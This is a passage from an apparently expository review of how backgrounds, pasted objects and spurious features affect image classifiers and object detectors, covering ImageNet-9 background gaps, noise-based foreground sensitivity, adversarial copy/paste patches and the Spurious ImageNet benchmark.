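Unnatural edges are harder to rule out as a cause. Wang and Su compared the directions of edges in the original and edited pictures and found them about 98 to 99 percent alike. This is weak evidence of realism, since most of each picture was unedited. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar made a better comparison in *ContextShift* (2026). They cut objects out of COCO photographs and either moved them within the same photograph or put them on a new background. Both edits leave cut edges. Across five detectors, moving an object reduced the number of detections by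 9 percent on average, while new natural backgrounds reduced it by 31 to 44 percent. The pattern was the same with different blending methods, and detectors also missed more of the objects in unusual places in unedited photographs. Edges therefore don't explain most of the background effect. They could still explain part of a pasted elephant's effect on recognition of the chair beside it, which these experiments did not measure.

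*MObI* (2025) tests the effect on untouched objects more directly. After a generative model redrew one object in a driving scene, the detector's boxes around the other objects barely changed. This fits the idea that seamless edits do little harm, but the model redrew an existing object instead of adding an unrelated one, and the detector also used laser range measurements.

Pooling is the step in which a network shrinks its internal maps by merging neighbouring positions. Azulay and Weiss had shown earlier in 2018 that pooling can make the features change noticeably when an object moves by a few pixels. This could explain why the elephant's own label changed as it moved, but it less easily explains why a chair that stayed still became a couch.

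An object's position still affects whether newer detectors find it. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to add strange objects to photographs of roads, then tested detectors that search for whatever a text prompt describes. One of these, Grounding DINO, missed 582 of 3,539 added objects (16 percent) when prompted with "object", compared with 25 of 179 real ones (14 percent). Position affected detection more than the type of object did. Even when the researchers added only robots, the misses clustered in particular parts of the road. Those parts differed from scene to scene, so the misses aren't tied to fixed areas of the frame. The clusters suggest that something in the surroundings affects detection, although the paper's maps average over many overlapping objects and would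 hide any differences from one pixel to the next.

To test the role of learned context, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to another place in the same photograph, which meant the detector had already handled every pair of categories together. It still made errors, so unfamiliar combinations are not necessary to cause them. The errors did seem to depend on context, though. The detector labeled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control, and the base of a plant near a person's hand as a handbag or a cup. The test used only four photographs, and the copied objects often covered something else in the scene.

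The last of the five causes applies only to detectors. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object and keep the one with the highest confidence. If the elephant hides the object in that box, the detector may keep a box it previously discarded, which can in turn cause it to discard another. This chain could affect objects some distance away. It can't be the only reason context affects detectors, because Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same rise in missed objects in Deformable DETR and RF-DETR, which don't use this step.

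Interference remains the most plausible cause of errors on objects that the pasted one doesn't touch, and it would affect classifiers too. If interference is the cause, errors should be more common when the two objects are close together, because they share more of the network's internal map. In a preliminary trial, Wang and Su inserted a bird into 50 photographs. Placing it at random led to 1,454 errors, while placing it beside an existing object led to 2,529 in the same number of pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a network that makes a second pass over the picture and weakens the features around the object of interest, much as a person looks again at a confusing scene.

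### Distractors in front of a classifier

Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024), in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, ran a similar test on classifiers. They pasted one COCO photograph onto another, shrunk to a tenth of its area, at a random place along the edge, where it was less likely to hide anything important. They used 1,150 photographs and four kinds of distractor, which differed in two ways.

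The distractors differed in salience and in meaning. Salience is how much a region stands out from its surroundings in colour, brightness and the direction of its lines. A program mapped the salience of each picture before and after the paste. A distractor counted as salient if it changed the map more than 95 percent of random pastes did, and as inconspicuous if it changed the map less than 95 percent of them did. To measure similarity in meaning, the researchers compared captions that people had written for the two photographs. The control distractor was inconspicuous and similar in meaning to the main picture, so it served mostly to show the effect of pasting itself. The salient distractor was also similar in meaning, but it stood out.

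The researchers tested ResNet-50, ViT-B16 (a vision transformer, which exchanges information between all parts of the picture in every layer) and a CLIP version of each. They counted an answer as right if any of the network's top five labels matched an object in the main photograph. The control distractor changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and the salient one by at most 0.5. Distractors with a different meaning did more harm:

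| Model | Accuracy without distractor (%) | Fall with unrelated, inconspicuous distractor (points) | Fall with unrelated, salient distractor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| ViT-B16 | 42.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B16 | 43.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The distractor's content mattered more than its salience, but most of the differences are small. ResNet-50's fall of 2.6 points corresponds to about 30 photographs. Making the distractor salient as well seems to have helped the model, but this is probably chance. CLIP ViT-B16's fall of 5.7 points corresponds to about 65 photographs and is harder to dismiss.

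The scoring misses some of the effect. If the main photograph and a salient distractor both show elephants, the classifier can respond to the wrong elephant and still get the answer right. Opiełka and colleagues found this in one of their examples and warn that their method may underestimate the effect of salient distractors. The scoring also accepts any of five labels, so it misses changes in the top label. Salient distractors did affect the networks internally, disturbing the later layers of the ordinary ResNets more than those of most of the transformers.

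### Objects chosen to mislead

Adding a random object shows what usually happens when something irrelevant enters a picture. If testers instead search for an object that causes errors, the failure rate depends on how hard they search. Techzine's *Researchers fool computer vision with unexpected adjacent object* describes a security talk in which the speakers put a piece of fruit next to a stop sign, and the program recognised the fruit but missed the sign. The speakers were looking for combinations that fail, so the example can't show how often fruit has this effect.

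Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated such a search for an ImageNet classifier. They looked for ordinary pictures that, when pasted as a patch onto photographs with one label, make the classifier output another specified label. A generator first produced artificial patches that had this effect. The program then searched 265,457 natural pictures for those whose features most resembled the artificial patches, tested the 300 closest matches at random positions, and kept ten. It excluded any picture for which the classifier ranked the target label among its top ten, so a success could not come from pasting in the object that the label names.

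Patches showing cats made the classifier label envelopes "carton" and photocopiers "printer", and patches showing young children made it label a bicycle for two "tricycle". For each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, Casper and colleagues tried to produce the five labels that the classifier most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 patches, 6.9 percent produced the intended label at least half the time. Among patches cut from photographs of the intended object, 10.4 percent did, so the pictures of other things found by the search were about two thirds as effective as pictures of the object itself.

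Unrelated labels were much harder to produce. When the researchers tried to make the classifier label clothing as vehicles and traffic signs, only one patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time, though 54 percent worked on at least one photograph. A single natural patch rarely changes the label across a whole category, but with enough attempts, almost any pair of labels produces a failure on some photograph. These figures count only changes into one specified label, so they aren't comparable with a flip rate.

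Testers can choose backgrounds in the same way, as *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) does for 40 ImageNet classifiers.

### Do newer models still fail?

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models still depend on which objects appear together. They first calculated which COCO categories co-occur more or less often than chance. On real photographs, every model they scored did 5.4 to 11.0 points worse when an object appeared with others it is not usually seen with. Unusual photographs may be harder for other reasons, so they also generated 5,523 scenes with one main object and up to five others, either typical or atypical for it.

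In these scenes, the number of objects mattered much less than which objects they were. The researchers fine-tuned a classifier based on DINOv3, a network first trained on unlabelled pictures. Unlike an ordinary ImageNet classifier, it could output several labels per scene. Its score, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels, fell from 91.3 with no companions to 88.6 with four typical ones. With four atypical ones, it fell from 92.0 to 48.0. Co-DINO, a detector, lost 5.3 points of average precision with typical companions and 10.6 with atypical ones. The two scores measure different things, but the classifier's much larger fall with atypical companions fits the idea that summarising the whole picture at once makes interference worse.

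Those scores cover every object in the scene, so part of the fall could come from failing to name the companions. When only the main object was scored, the classifier's success at naming it fell from 98 to 67 percent in scenes with companions that never appear with it in COCO. Human viewers' success fell only from 98.3 to 97.3 percent, so the object was still clearly visible. The classifier could also name several objects in one image, so having to choose between a spoon and the dog can't explain its errors.

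These scenes were generated separately, so the comparison is less direct than moving one elephant across one photograph. The weakness also varies among current models. Grounding DINO, without extra training on COCO, averaged 93.3 with typical accompanying objects and 90.9 with atypical ones, and scored 92.4 on combinations that never occur in COCO.

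## How much of a prediction comes from the background?

Pasting an elephant into a scene changes only part of the labelled object's surroundings. Xiao and colleagues also tested replacing the whole background, and removing the object while keeping the background. They did this with ImageNet-9, a test set they built from ImageNet photographs. It groups 370 of ImageNet's labels into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images in each. The classes are broad because too few photographs per original label came with a box marking the object.

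Each test image has seven edited versions:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | Unchanged | Black |
| Shape blacked out | Black, in the object's outline | Unchanged |
| Box blacked out | Hidden by a black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Tiled background | Hidden by copies of a background strip | Unchanged |
| Same-class background | Unchanged | From a photograph of the same class |
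| Random-class background | Unchanged | From a photograph of a random class |
| Next-class background | Unchanged | From the next class on the list |

A program called GrabCut found the outline of each object, and people removed test images with very bad outlines. Xiao and colleagues did not use image generators to hide objects, because a generator trained on many images of insects on flowers might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

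### The background gap

The obvious comparison is between the original photographs and the same objects on random backgrounds. But the pasted pictures also have rough edges and traces of the old background, and either could cause errors. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare two pasted sets:

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

Both sets went through the same cutting and pasting, so its side effects should largely cancel out. The gap then measures the effect of replacing a background that suits the class with one that gives no information about the class.

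A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2 percent on the originals, 82.3 percent with same-class backgrounds and 76.3 percent with random-class ones. Its background gap is the difference between the last two scores, 6.0 points. Comparing the random-class pictures with the originals would have given 19.9 points, but accuracy falls by 13.9 points even when the new background comes from the right class.

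Editing damage probably doesn't explain all of those 13.9 points. The classes are so broad that a duck pasted onto dry grassland from an ostrich photograph counts as a same-class picture, so the swap also removes scenery that suits ducks. Pasting can also do little damage. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds as a control, which changed accuracy by no more than one point for 18 of 20 classifiers on one set of photographs and 14 of 20 on another. However, that test used outlines drawn by people, and GrabCut's may be worse.

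The gap slightly understates the difference between right and wrong backgrounds. For a random background to carry no information, its class must sometimes be the object's own, which happens one time in nine. If accuracy is s with a background of the right class and w with one of a wrong class, then

gap = s − (s/9 + 8w/9) = 8/9 × (s − w)

so a gap of 6.0 points means a difference of about 6.8. There is sampling error too. With 4,050 pictures in each set, the margin of error is roughly 1.8 points either way if we treat the sets as independent.

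The gap varies a lot with the network and its training:

| Classifier | Originals (%) | Same-class background (%) | Random-class background (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, trained on ImageNet | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, trained on ImageNet | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
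| ResNet-50, trained on a quarter as many images of the nine classes | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 |

The networks in the third and fourth rows both score about 76 percent with random-class backgrounds, but one gap is more than twice the other. This difference comes entirely from the same-class pictures, where the network trained on the nine classes scores 7.6 points higher. Either the ImageNet network gains less from a suitable background, or pasting hurts it more and it copes better with unsuitable backgrounds. We can't tell from these scores which explanation is right, so the gap is hard to interpret.

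Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why ImageNet training gives a smaller gap, but they did not settle the question. Training on 144 narrow labels instead of nine broad classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and in a separate experiment the amount of training data made almost no difference. Training on randomly paired objects and backgrounds nearly removed the gap but somewhat reduced accuracy on the original images.

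### Backgrounds without objects

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with the object hidden. These networks classified 42 to 49 percent of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. A network trained on ordinary photographs scored 41 percent on tiled backgrounds, compared with 50 percent for a network trained only on tiled backgrounds. Ordinary training therefore teaches a network most of what it can learn from backgrounds, even though the objects are visible too.

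Some of this accuracy comes from the hidden object's size, which is a clue to its class. The black rectangle or patch of tiling that replaces the object shows how large it was. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23 percent on the background-only tests.

Guessing one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels from the background is much harder than guessing one of nine classes. Bersch and colleagues removed the objects with an inpainting program, which fills a hole with plausible scenery, and a person checked each result. Six representative models still gave the correct label for an average of 13.3 percent of the empty scenes, compared with 0.1 percent expected by chance. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 labels most similar to the correct one, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance. The inpainting program may have left hints of the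 missing object, which is why Xiao and colleagues avoided such programs.

Accuracy fell much less, by 12 to 16 points, when Bersch and colleagues made the reverse edit and put the objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds, so the models rely mainly on the object. But the two results don't show that the object and background each contribute a fixed percentage to a prediction, because the effect of a background depends on what else is in the picture.

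### Which photographs need their background?

To study individual photographs, Xiao and colleagues compared three predictions for each one: the answer for the full photograph, for the object on a random-class background, and for the tiled background alone. Whether each answer is right or wrong determines the category:

| Category | Full photograph | Object on a random background | Background alone |
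|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Background and object both required | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Background misleads | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Background and object together mislead | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Background irrelevant | Same as for the object | Same as for the full photograph | Either |

For the network trained on the smaller nine-class set, about 35 percent of the test photographs fall in the first two categories. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needs the background to classify these correctly. Only 3 percent fall in the "background misleads" category.

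The 35 percent figure is probably too high, because a random background can point to another class as well as removing the original background. The same network scored 63.2 percent on objects against black and 53.6 percent on objects against random backgrounds, so about 10 points of its errors come from adding the wrong scenery. Its score against black was 23 points lower than on the original images, and some of that loss comes from cutting out the objects and from the unfamiliar black surround.

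The figure also comes from the weakest ResNet-50 in the earlier table. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the accuracies imply that the model classifies at least 20 percent of photographs correctly when it sees the full photograph but incorrectly when the object is on a random background. The share could be larger, since some photographs go from wrong to right, which offsets part of the drop in accuracy.

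### Choosing the worst background

Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would make the classifier output the background's class instead of the object's. Using networks trained on the larger nine-class set, they found at least one such background for 87.5 percent of the objects.

A few backgrounds changed the prediction very often. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52 percent of non-insect objects as insects, though most insect backgrounds worked on far fewer. For 67 percent of the non-insect objects, at least one insect background caused this error.

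As with the search for misleading patches, the 87.5 percent depends on the number of attempts. If each background had a 1 in 1,000 chance of overriding a given object, and the attempts were independent, trying 2,000 backgrounds would succeed for about 86 percent of objects (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since the same few backgrounds succeed repeatedly. The 87.5 percent shows that an object rarely guarantees the right answer, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on unusual photographs.

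*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* limits the search by assigning one kind of background to each kind of object. It uses eight animals and vehicles from COCO and eight backgrounds, such as sea, grass and buildings. The paper used 20 classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible ways to pair them, then tested that pairing on 20 other classifiers with 1,600 new photographs. For the 14 test classifiers that passed the paste-back control, average accuracy was 50.3 percent over random pairings and 43.7 percent on the hardest one. The classifiers could answer only with one of the eight object labels, so they could not name the background.

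Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused much of this 6.6-point fall. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. The rarity of the combinations doesn't fully explain the pattern. Trucks seldom appear with the sea in COCO, but 37 percent of its airplane photographs include a building. The effect also varied by object. In the classifiers used to choose the pairing, airplanes lost 51 points of accuracy on buildings compared with plain grey, while no background changed the accuracy for dogs by more than about 2 points.

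### Better classifiers use backgrounds more and resist them better

Xiao and colleagues found that classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on every edited set, including the backgrounds without objects. These classifiers also tended to have smaller background gaps, but the most accurate of the five ImageNet-trained networks in the paper's main table had a gap of 7.8 points, larger than ResNet-50's 6.0.

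In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) independently found the same two trends in 32 networks. They covered the object in 31,801 ImageNet photographs with a white patch and had each network assign one of the 1,000 labels. ResNet-18 was right 0.9 percent of the time, and a much larger network, first trained on about a billion images, was right 5.9 percent of the time. When they kept the object and replaced the background with white or a texture, the stronger networks lost less accuracy.

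Imperfect masking might explain part of the first trend. Sehwag and colleagues note that the boxes don't always cover every object, so a photograph of several ants may still contain an ant after masking, which a better network would be more likely to recognise. To allow for such errors, they compared each network with ResNet-18 on the same pictures, but this doesn't help if the stronger network is better at recognising objects left unmasked. Their background swaps also have no control using backgrounds from the same class, so the losses include the effect of editing the picture.

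The two trends are compatible because they depend on different comparisons. A network recognises a class from the background alone only if the background evidence is stronger than whatever else is in the scene. To resist a misleading background, it needs object evidence that is stronger than the background evidence. It can improve at both if its response to objects grows faster than its response to backgrounds.

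In an invented example, a fish and some clutter appear against a meadow taken from a dog photograph. In a weak network, the fish adds 3 to the "fish" score, the meadow adds 2 to the "dog" score, and the clutter adds 2.5 to the "bird" score. In a strong network, the fish adds 9 and the meadow adds 4, while the clutter still adds 2.5.

| Picture | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| Fish on the meadow | Fish (3) | Fish (9) |
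| Fish on a meadow with twice the effect | Dog (4) | Fish (9) |
| Meadow alone | Bird (2.5) | Dog (4) |

The strong network gets more evidence from the meadow, so it correctly guesses that the empty scene came from a dog photograph. The meadow also misleads it more when the object is a fish, but it still answers correctly because its score for the fish has grown by even more.

This example treats the object's score as fixed, but the background can also weaken it. Bersch and colleagues studied ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides each picture into small squares called patches. They checked which label each patch supported at the last layer. As the background became less related to the object, most of the additional errors occurred in pictures where few patches supported the object's label, so the background had interfered with recognising the object itself.

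In another kind of error, many patches supported the correct label but the network still gave a different one. The correct label was usually the network's second choice, and it was in the top five 98.7 percent of the time. Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule that sometimes promotes the second label when the patches supporting it are close together. The rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although they chose its settings on the same 75,000 pictures they tested it on. So some of the information needed for the correct answer was still available just before the network gave its answer.

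### Newer networks

Transformers don't always have a smaller gap than convolutional networks. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) tested early vision transformers on ImageNet-9. Changed backgrounds affected them less than BiT, a family of large convolutional networks, but more than an ordinary ResNet-50.

*DECAF* (You, 2026) used the same-class and random-class pictures to study 72 models, 24 of them existing ImageNet classifiers. The study was designed to test a method of explaining predictions, but it also showed a limit of the background gap, which is that a classifier can barely respond to one change of background and still be sensitive to others. It selected pairs in which changing the background moved the score by less than 0.02, so they contribute almost nothing to the gap. For some of these pairs, corrupting the background in another way changed the label or moved its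 probability by at least 0.20.

You's method finds many of these cases by gradually revealing both pictures and recording how far their scores diverge as it does so. When it ranked pairs by this divergence, it placed a sensitive pair above an insensitive one 88 percent of the time.

Bersch and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence. They tested 35 models, including newer convolutional networks and transformers, and found losses of 9 to 19 points. These losses differ from a background gap because the researchers chose backgrounds by similarity instead of at random. The study has good controls. The average loss was 14.5 points, and 9.9 points remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for how difficult each object and background was on its own. Also adjusting for abrupt edges, on a separate sample, hardly changed the trend.

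Natural scenes such as forests or snow were the main source of interference. Scenes with people or buildings more often had the opposite effect, with accuracy rising as the object became less related to the scene. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they didn't test this.

Other benchmarks test the effect of the background without cutting objects out of photographs. ObjectCompose creates new backgrounds with generative models, and CounterAnimal sorts real animal photographs by whether the background is common for the species.

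### Noise on the object or the background

Replacing a background also introduces new scenery. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) avoided this by adding random noise to the existing pixels. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, and paid workers to outline every object. For each test photograph, they made one copy with noise only on the object and another with noise only on the background. They did this ten times at each of seven noise levels.

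Let a(object) be accuracy with noise on the object, a accuracy with noise on the background, and m the mean of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a − a(object)) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if noise on the object does more harm, and negative if noise on the background does.

The denominator is the largest difference possible for a given mean accuracy. Suppose a network scores 90 percent with a noisy background and 70 percent with a noisy object. The mean is 80 percent, so the two accuracies could differ by at most 40 points (100 and 60), and RFS is 20/40 = 0.5. Another network scores 98 and 92 percent. The difference is only 6 points, but the most it could be with a mean of 95 percent is 10, so RFS is 0.6. Without this correction, a network that resists noise well would seem to hardly distinguish objects from backgrounds.

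On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background. The ResNets with the lowest RFS had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, since earlier work had linked background use to vulnerability to such alterations. But it fits one ImageNet-9 result, in which adversarial training didn't reduce the background gap. CLIP models also had lower RFS than ordinary networks of the same type.

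As the noise increased, transformers became more sensitive to the object relative to the background, while ResNets changed little. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention away from a corrupted region. Vision transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet had much higher RFS than DeiT, a similar design trained on the standard version with heavily altered images. The models differed in both training data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show which matters.

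Sensitivity also varied by class. For ships, many networks were more sensitive to noise on the background than on the ship. Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the answer often highlighted water for ships, and twigs or bird feeders for birds. On average, however, the heat maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree in every type of network, so heat maps alone would not have revealed the large differences in RFS.

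RFS and the background gap measure different kinds of dependence on the background. Noise doesn't look like the usual background of another class, so it contains no misleading scenery. It can still disrupt features that the classifier uses, or interfere with the features of the object next to it. A network could have a small background gap and a low RFS if it ignored the kind of scene but needed the area around the object to be free of noise.

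### Small and off-centre objects

ImageNet objects are usually large and near the centre. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) reports that the box around the object covers about half the picture on average. To see how backgrounds affect less prominent objects, the researchers made Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They erased each object and filled the hole, then pasted the object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or one from a random photograph.

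These are the results for ConvNeXt-Base, which scored 85.9 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background (%) | Corner, own background (%) | Centre, random background (%) | Corner, random background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6 | 50.1 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| 9/64 | 74.4 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
| 1/4 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |

Changing the background of a centred object lowers accuracy by 12 points when the object fills a quarter of the picture and by 39 points when it fills a sixteenth. Size alone explains part of the low accuracy, since accuracy is also lowest for the smallest objects on their own backgrounds. But it doesn't explain why changing the background makes about three times as much difference for the smaller objects.

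Position matters less. At the smallest size, changing the background lowers accuracy by 35 points in the corner and 39 in the centre. The drop is smaller in the corner because accuracy there is already lower, but it is larger as a proportion. Four other networks, including ResNet-50, showed the same pattern at that size. *ForAug* (2025) measures the effect of position more finely. It divides the picture into a three-by-three grid and compares accuracy in the other cells with accuracy in the centre.

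The difference between own and random backgrounds is larger than a proper background gap would be. Fatima and colleagues pasted the whole rectangle around each object, including the scenery inside it. This rectangle often blends into its own background but has a visible frame on a random one. Some photographs also contained unboxed objects, which stayed in the background. These help the classifier find the right label when the background is the object's own, but may compete with the added object when the background is random. A same-class control like the one in ImageNet-9 would have removed much of this difference.

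In a harder version, Fatima and colleagues placed ten animals, nearly all dog breeds, on backgrounds that strongly suggest another label, such as a volleyball court. With the animal in the corner at its largest size, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy fell from 79.8 percent on the original backgrounds to 17.0 percent on the misleading ones. With the smallest corner animals, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 29.6 percent to zero.

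## Can an irrelevant object alone trigger a label?

An irrelevant object alone can trigger some labels. Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". The same classifiers labelled graffiti with no train "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves with no animal "koala". Each of these objects has a high distractor-alone rate for the label it triggered.

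Neuhaus and colleagues call these features harmful because they are enough to produce the label when the labelled object is absent. A classifier might instead use a feeder as a person would, only to become more confident that a blurred bird is a hummingbird, and not label an empty feeder "hummingbird".

ImageNet has no label for bird feeders, but that does not justify labelling them "hummingbird". If "hummingbird" were only the least bad option, a classifier should spread its probability over many labels. In the paper's ten examples of feeders, however, one of the classifiers gave "hummingbird" a probability of 78 to 94 percent. The classifiers also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though ImageNet has a "bee" label.

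### Two kinds of harmful feature

In a spurious class extension, a classifier gives a label to images that belong to none of its classes. For example, a feeder is visible in about 15 percent of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15 percent, so the classifier learns to label any image with a hummingbird or a feeder "hummingbird".

A spurious shared feature appears with two labels, but more often with one of them. Jets of water, for example, appear in photographs of fountains but more often in photographs of fireboats. The classifier therefore treats a jet as evidence for "fireboat" and mislabels many fountains. A feature can be harmful in both ways. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in photographs of bees, which may be why the classifier labels a bee on a feeder as a hummingbird.

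Ordinary test accuracy can reveal the second kind because the test set contains fountains, some of which the classifier gets wrong. The test set has no empty feeders, so accuracy does not reveal the first kind. Each test photograph was included because someone judged that it showed one of the 1,000 labelled things.

A harmful feature can even raise test accuracy. For labels such as "puck" and "balance beam", automatic cropping often removes the object from the test photographs, so the classifier can get the expected answer only from the surroundings.

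### How to find harmful features

Nobody can list in advance every object that might trigger one of 1,000 labels. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for candidates inside a trained network, a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training. For each label, such as "hummingbird", they followed these steps:

1. Run the training photographs of hummingbirds through the network. For each photograph, multiply the strength of each of the 2,048 last-layer features by that feature's weight for "hummingbird". These products are the feature's contributions to the score.
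2. Find the main directions in which the contributions vary from one hummingbird photograph to another. The standard method for this is principal component analysis.
3. Take the 128 directions with the most variation. For each, start from a plain grey image and adjust its pixels, within a fixed limit, to increase that direction's contribution to the score as much as possible. Keep the ten directions whose images the network most confidently labels "hummingbird".
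4. Show a person each of these ten images, together with the five training photographs in which the direction contributes most and heat maps of the regions responsible. The person marks the direction as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than a hummingbird, the five photographs all show that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlight it instead of the bird.
5. Have a second person check the marked directions, and drop any on which the two disagree.

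An invented example with two features shows what a direction is. Suppose that one feature responds to red plastic and the other to glass bottles. In an average hummingbird photograph, each contributes 1 point to the "hummingbird" score. In photographs with a feeder, each contributes 3. Because the two rise together, the analysis finds a direction v that combines them equally. Write ψ(x) for the list of contributions in photograph x, and m for the average list. The direction's contribution to the score is

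α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) × (v · (ψ(x) − m))

Here v is (0.71, 0.71), because its length must be 1, and ψ(x) − m is (2, 2). The first factor is 1.41 and the second is 2.83, so their product, α, is 4. The feeder raises the score 4 points above the average. Adding up α for every direction, plus a constant, gives exactly the network's score for "hummingbird".

Combining features matters because a single feature rarely corresponds to one object. Singla and Feizi, whose Salient ImageNet project also looked for spurious features, examined the five most important single features for each label. For "hummingbird", these mostly responded to the same kinds of photograph, and none corresponded to the feeder. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method of combining features to the same network, one of the top five directions corresponded to the feeder.

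The image generated in step 3 gives the first sign that a feature is harmful. If the process turns a grey image into something like a feeder, and the network confidently labels the result "hummingbird", then the network can produce that label without a bird. This step requires an adversarially trained network, because the same process produces meaningless noise with an ordinary one.

The first person spent about 45 seconds on each label, or 13 hours in all, and marked 337 directions. After the second person's check, 322 features remained, spread over 230 labels. The count is incomplete because people saw only ten directions per label.

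The network used for the search labels only 57 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, while modern classifiers exceed 80 percent. Other classifiers might not share its weaknesses, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that would also mislead three ordinary classifiers. They ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by α, and checked the top 625 among those the first network had given the label in question. Of these, all four classifiers gave the label "freight car" to 179 photographs without a freight car, and "hummingbird" to 77 without a hummingbird. Many of those 77 showed red flowers, because OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers also searched the photo site Flickr for feeders.

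Fatima and colleagues erased the labelled objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and looked for labels that classifiers still assigned. Neuhaus and colleagues had identified some of the same labels, including "gondola", which houses along a river were enough to trigger.

### Spurious ImageNet and its score

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet to compare classifiers. They chose 100 of their features, each for a different label, and collected 75 real photographs per feature. Two people had to agree that each photograph contained the feature but not the object named by the label.

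The score, called the area under the curve (AUC), compares these photographs with ordinary test photographs of the labelled object. For hummingbirds, every photograph of a real hummingbird is paired with every photograph of a feeder without one. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives "hummingbird" a higher probability for the photograph of the real bird. A score of 1 means that every hummingbird photograph ranks above every feeder photograph, and a classifier that assigned probabilities at random would score 0.5.

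Suppose three hummingbird photographs get probabilities of 90, 80 and 40 percent, and three feeder photographs get 70, 30 and 10 percent. The hummingbird photograph has the higher probability in eight of the nine hummingbird-feeder pairs, all except 40 against 70, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

The published scores are averages over the 100 labels:

| Classifier | Training data | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
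| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 0.943 |
| BEiTv2-L | ImageNet-21k | 0.951 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 labels. These include "bird feeder", "flag" and "eucalyptus", so a network trained on it learns to recognize some of the objects that would otherwise trigger the wrong label. This probably explains part of the improvement. Training on ImageNet-21k isn't enough by itself, since two Swin transformers trained on it scored only 0.808 and 0.820.

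Some labels had very poor results that the averages don't show. For "flagpole", the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.279, meaning that in 72 percent of pairs it gave a higher "flagpole" probability to a flag without a pole than to a photograph of a real flagpole. Networks first trained on ImageNet-21k still had difficulty with some labels, including "bakery" and "wing", with scores as low as 0.5.

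AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a classifier can have a high AUC and still get the label wrong. If the hummingbirds got 97, 98 and 99 percent and the feeders got 70, 80 and 90 percent, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the classifier would still label every feeder "hummingbird". Something similar happened with "quill", a label that handwritten text can trigger. One ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70 percent of the photographs without a quill. The distractor-alone rate measures these errors directly, so a tester should report it next to the AUC.

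### The photographs were chosen because they mislead classifiers

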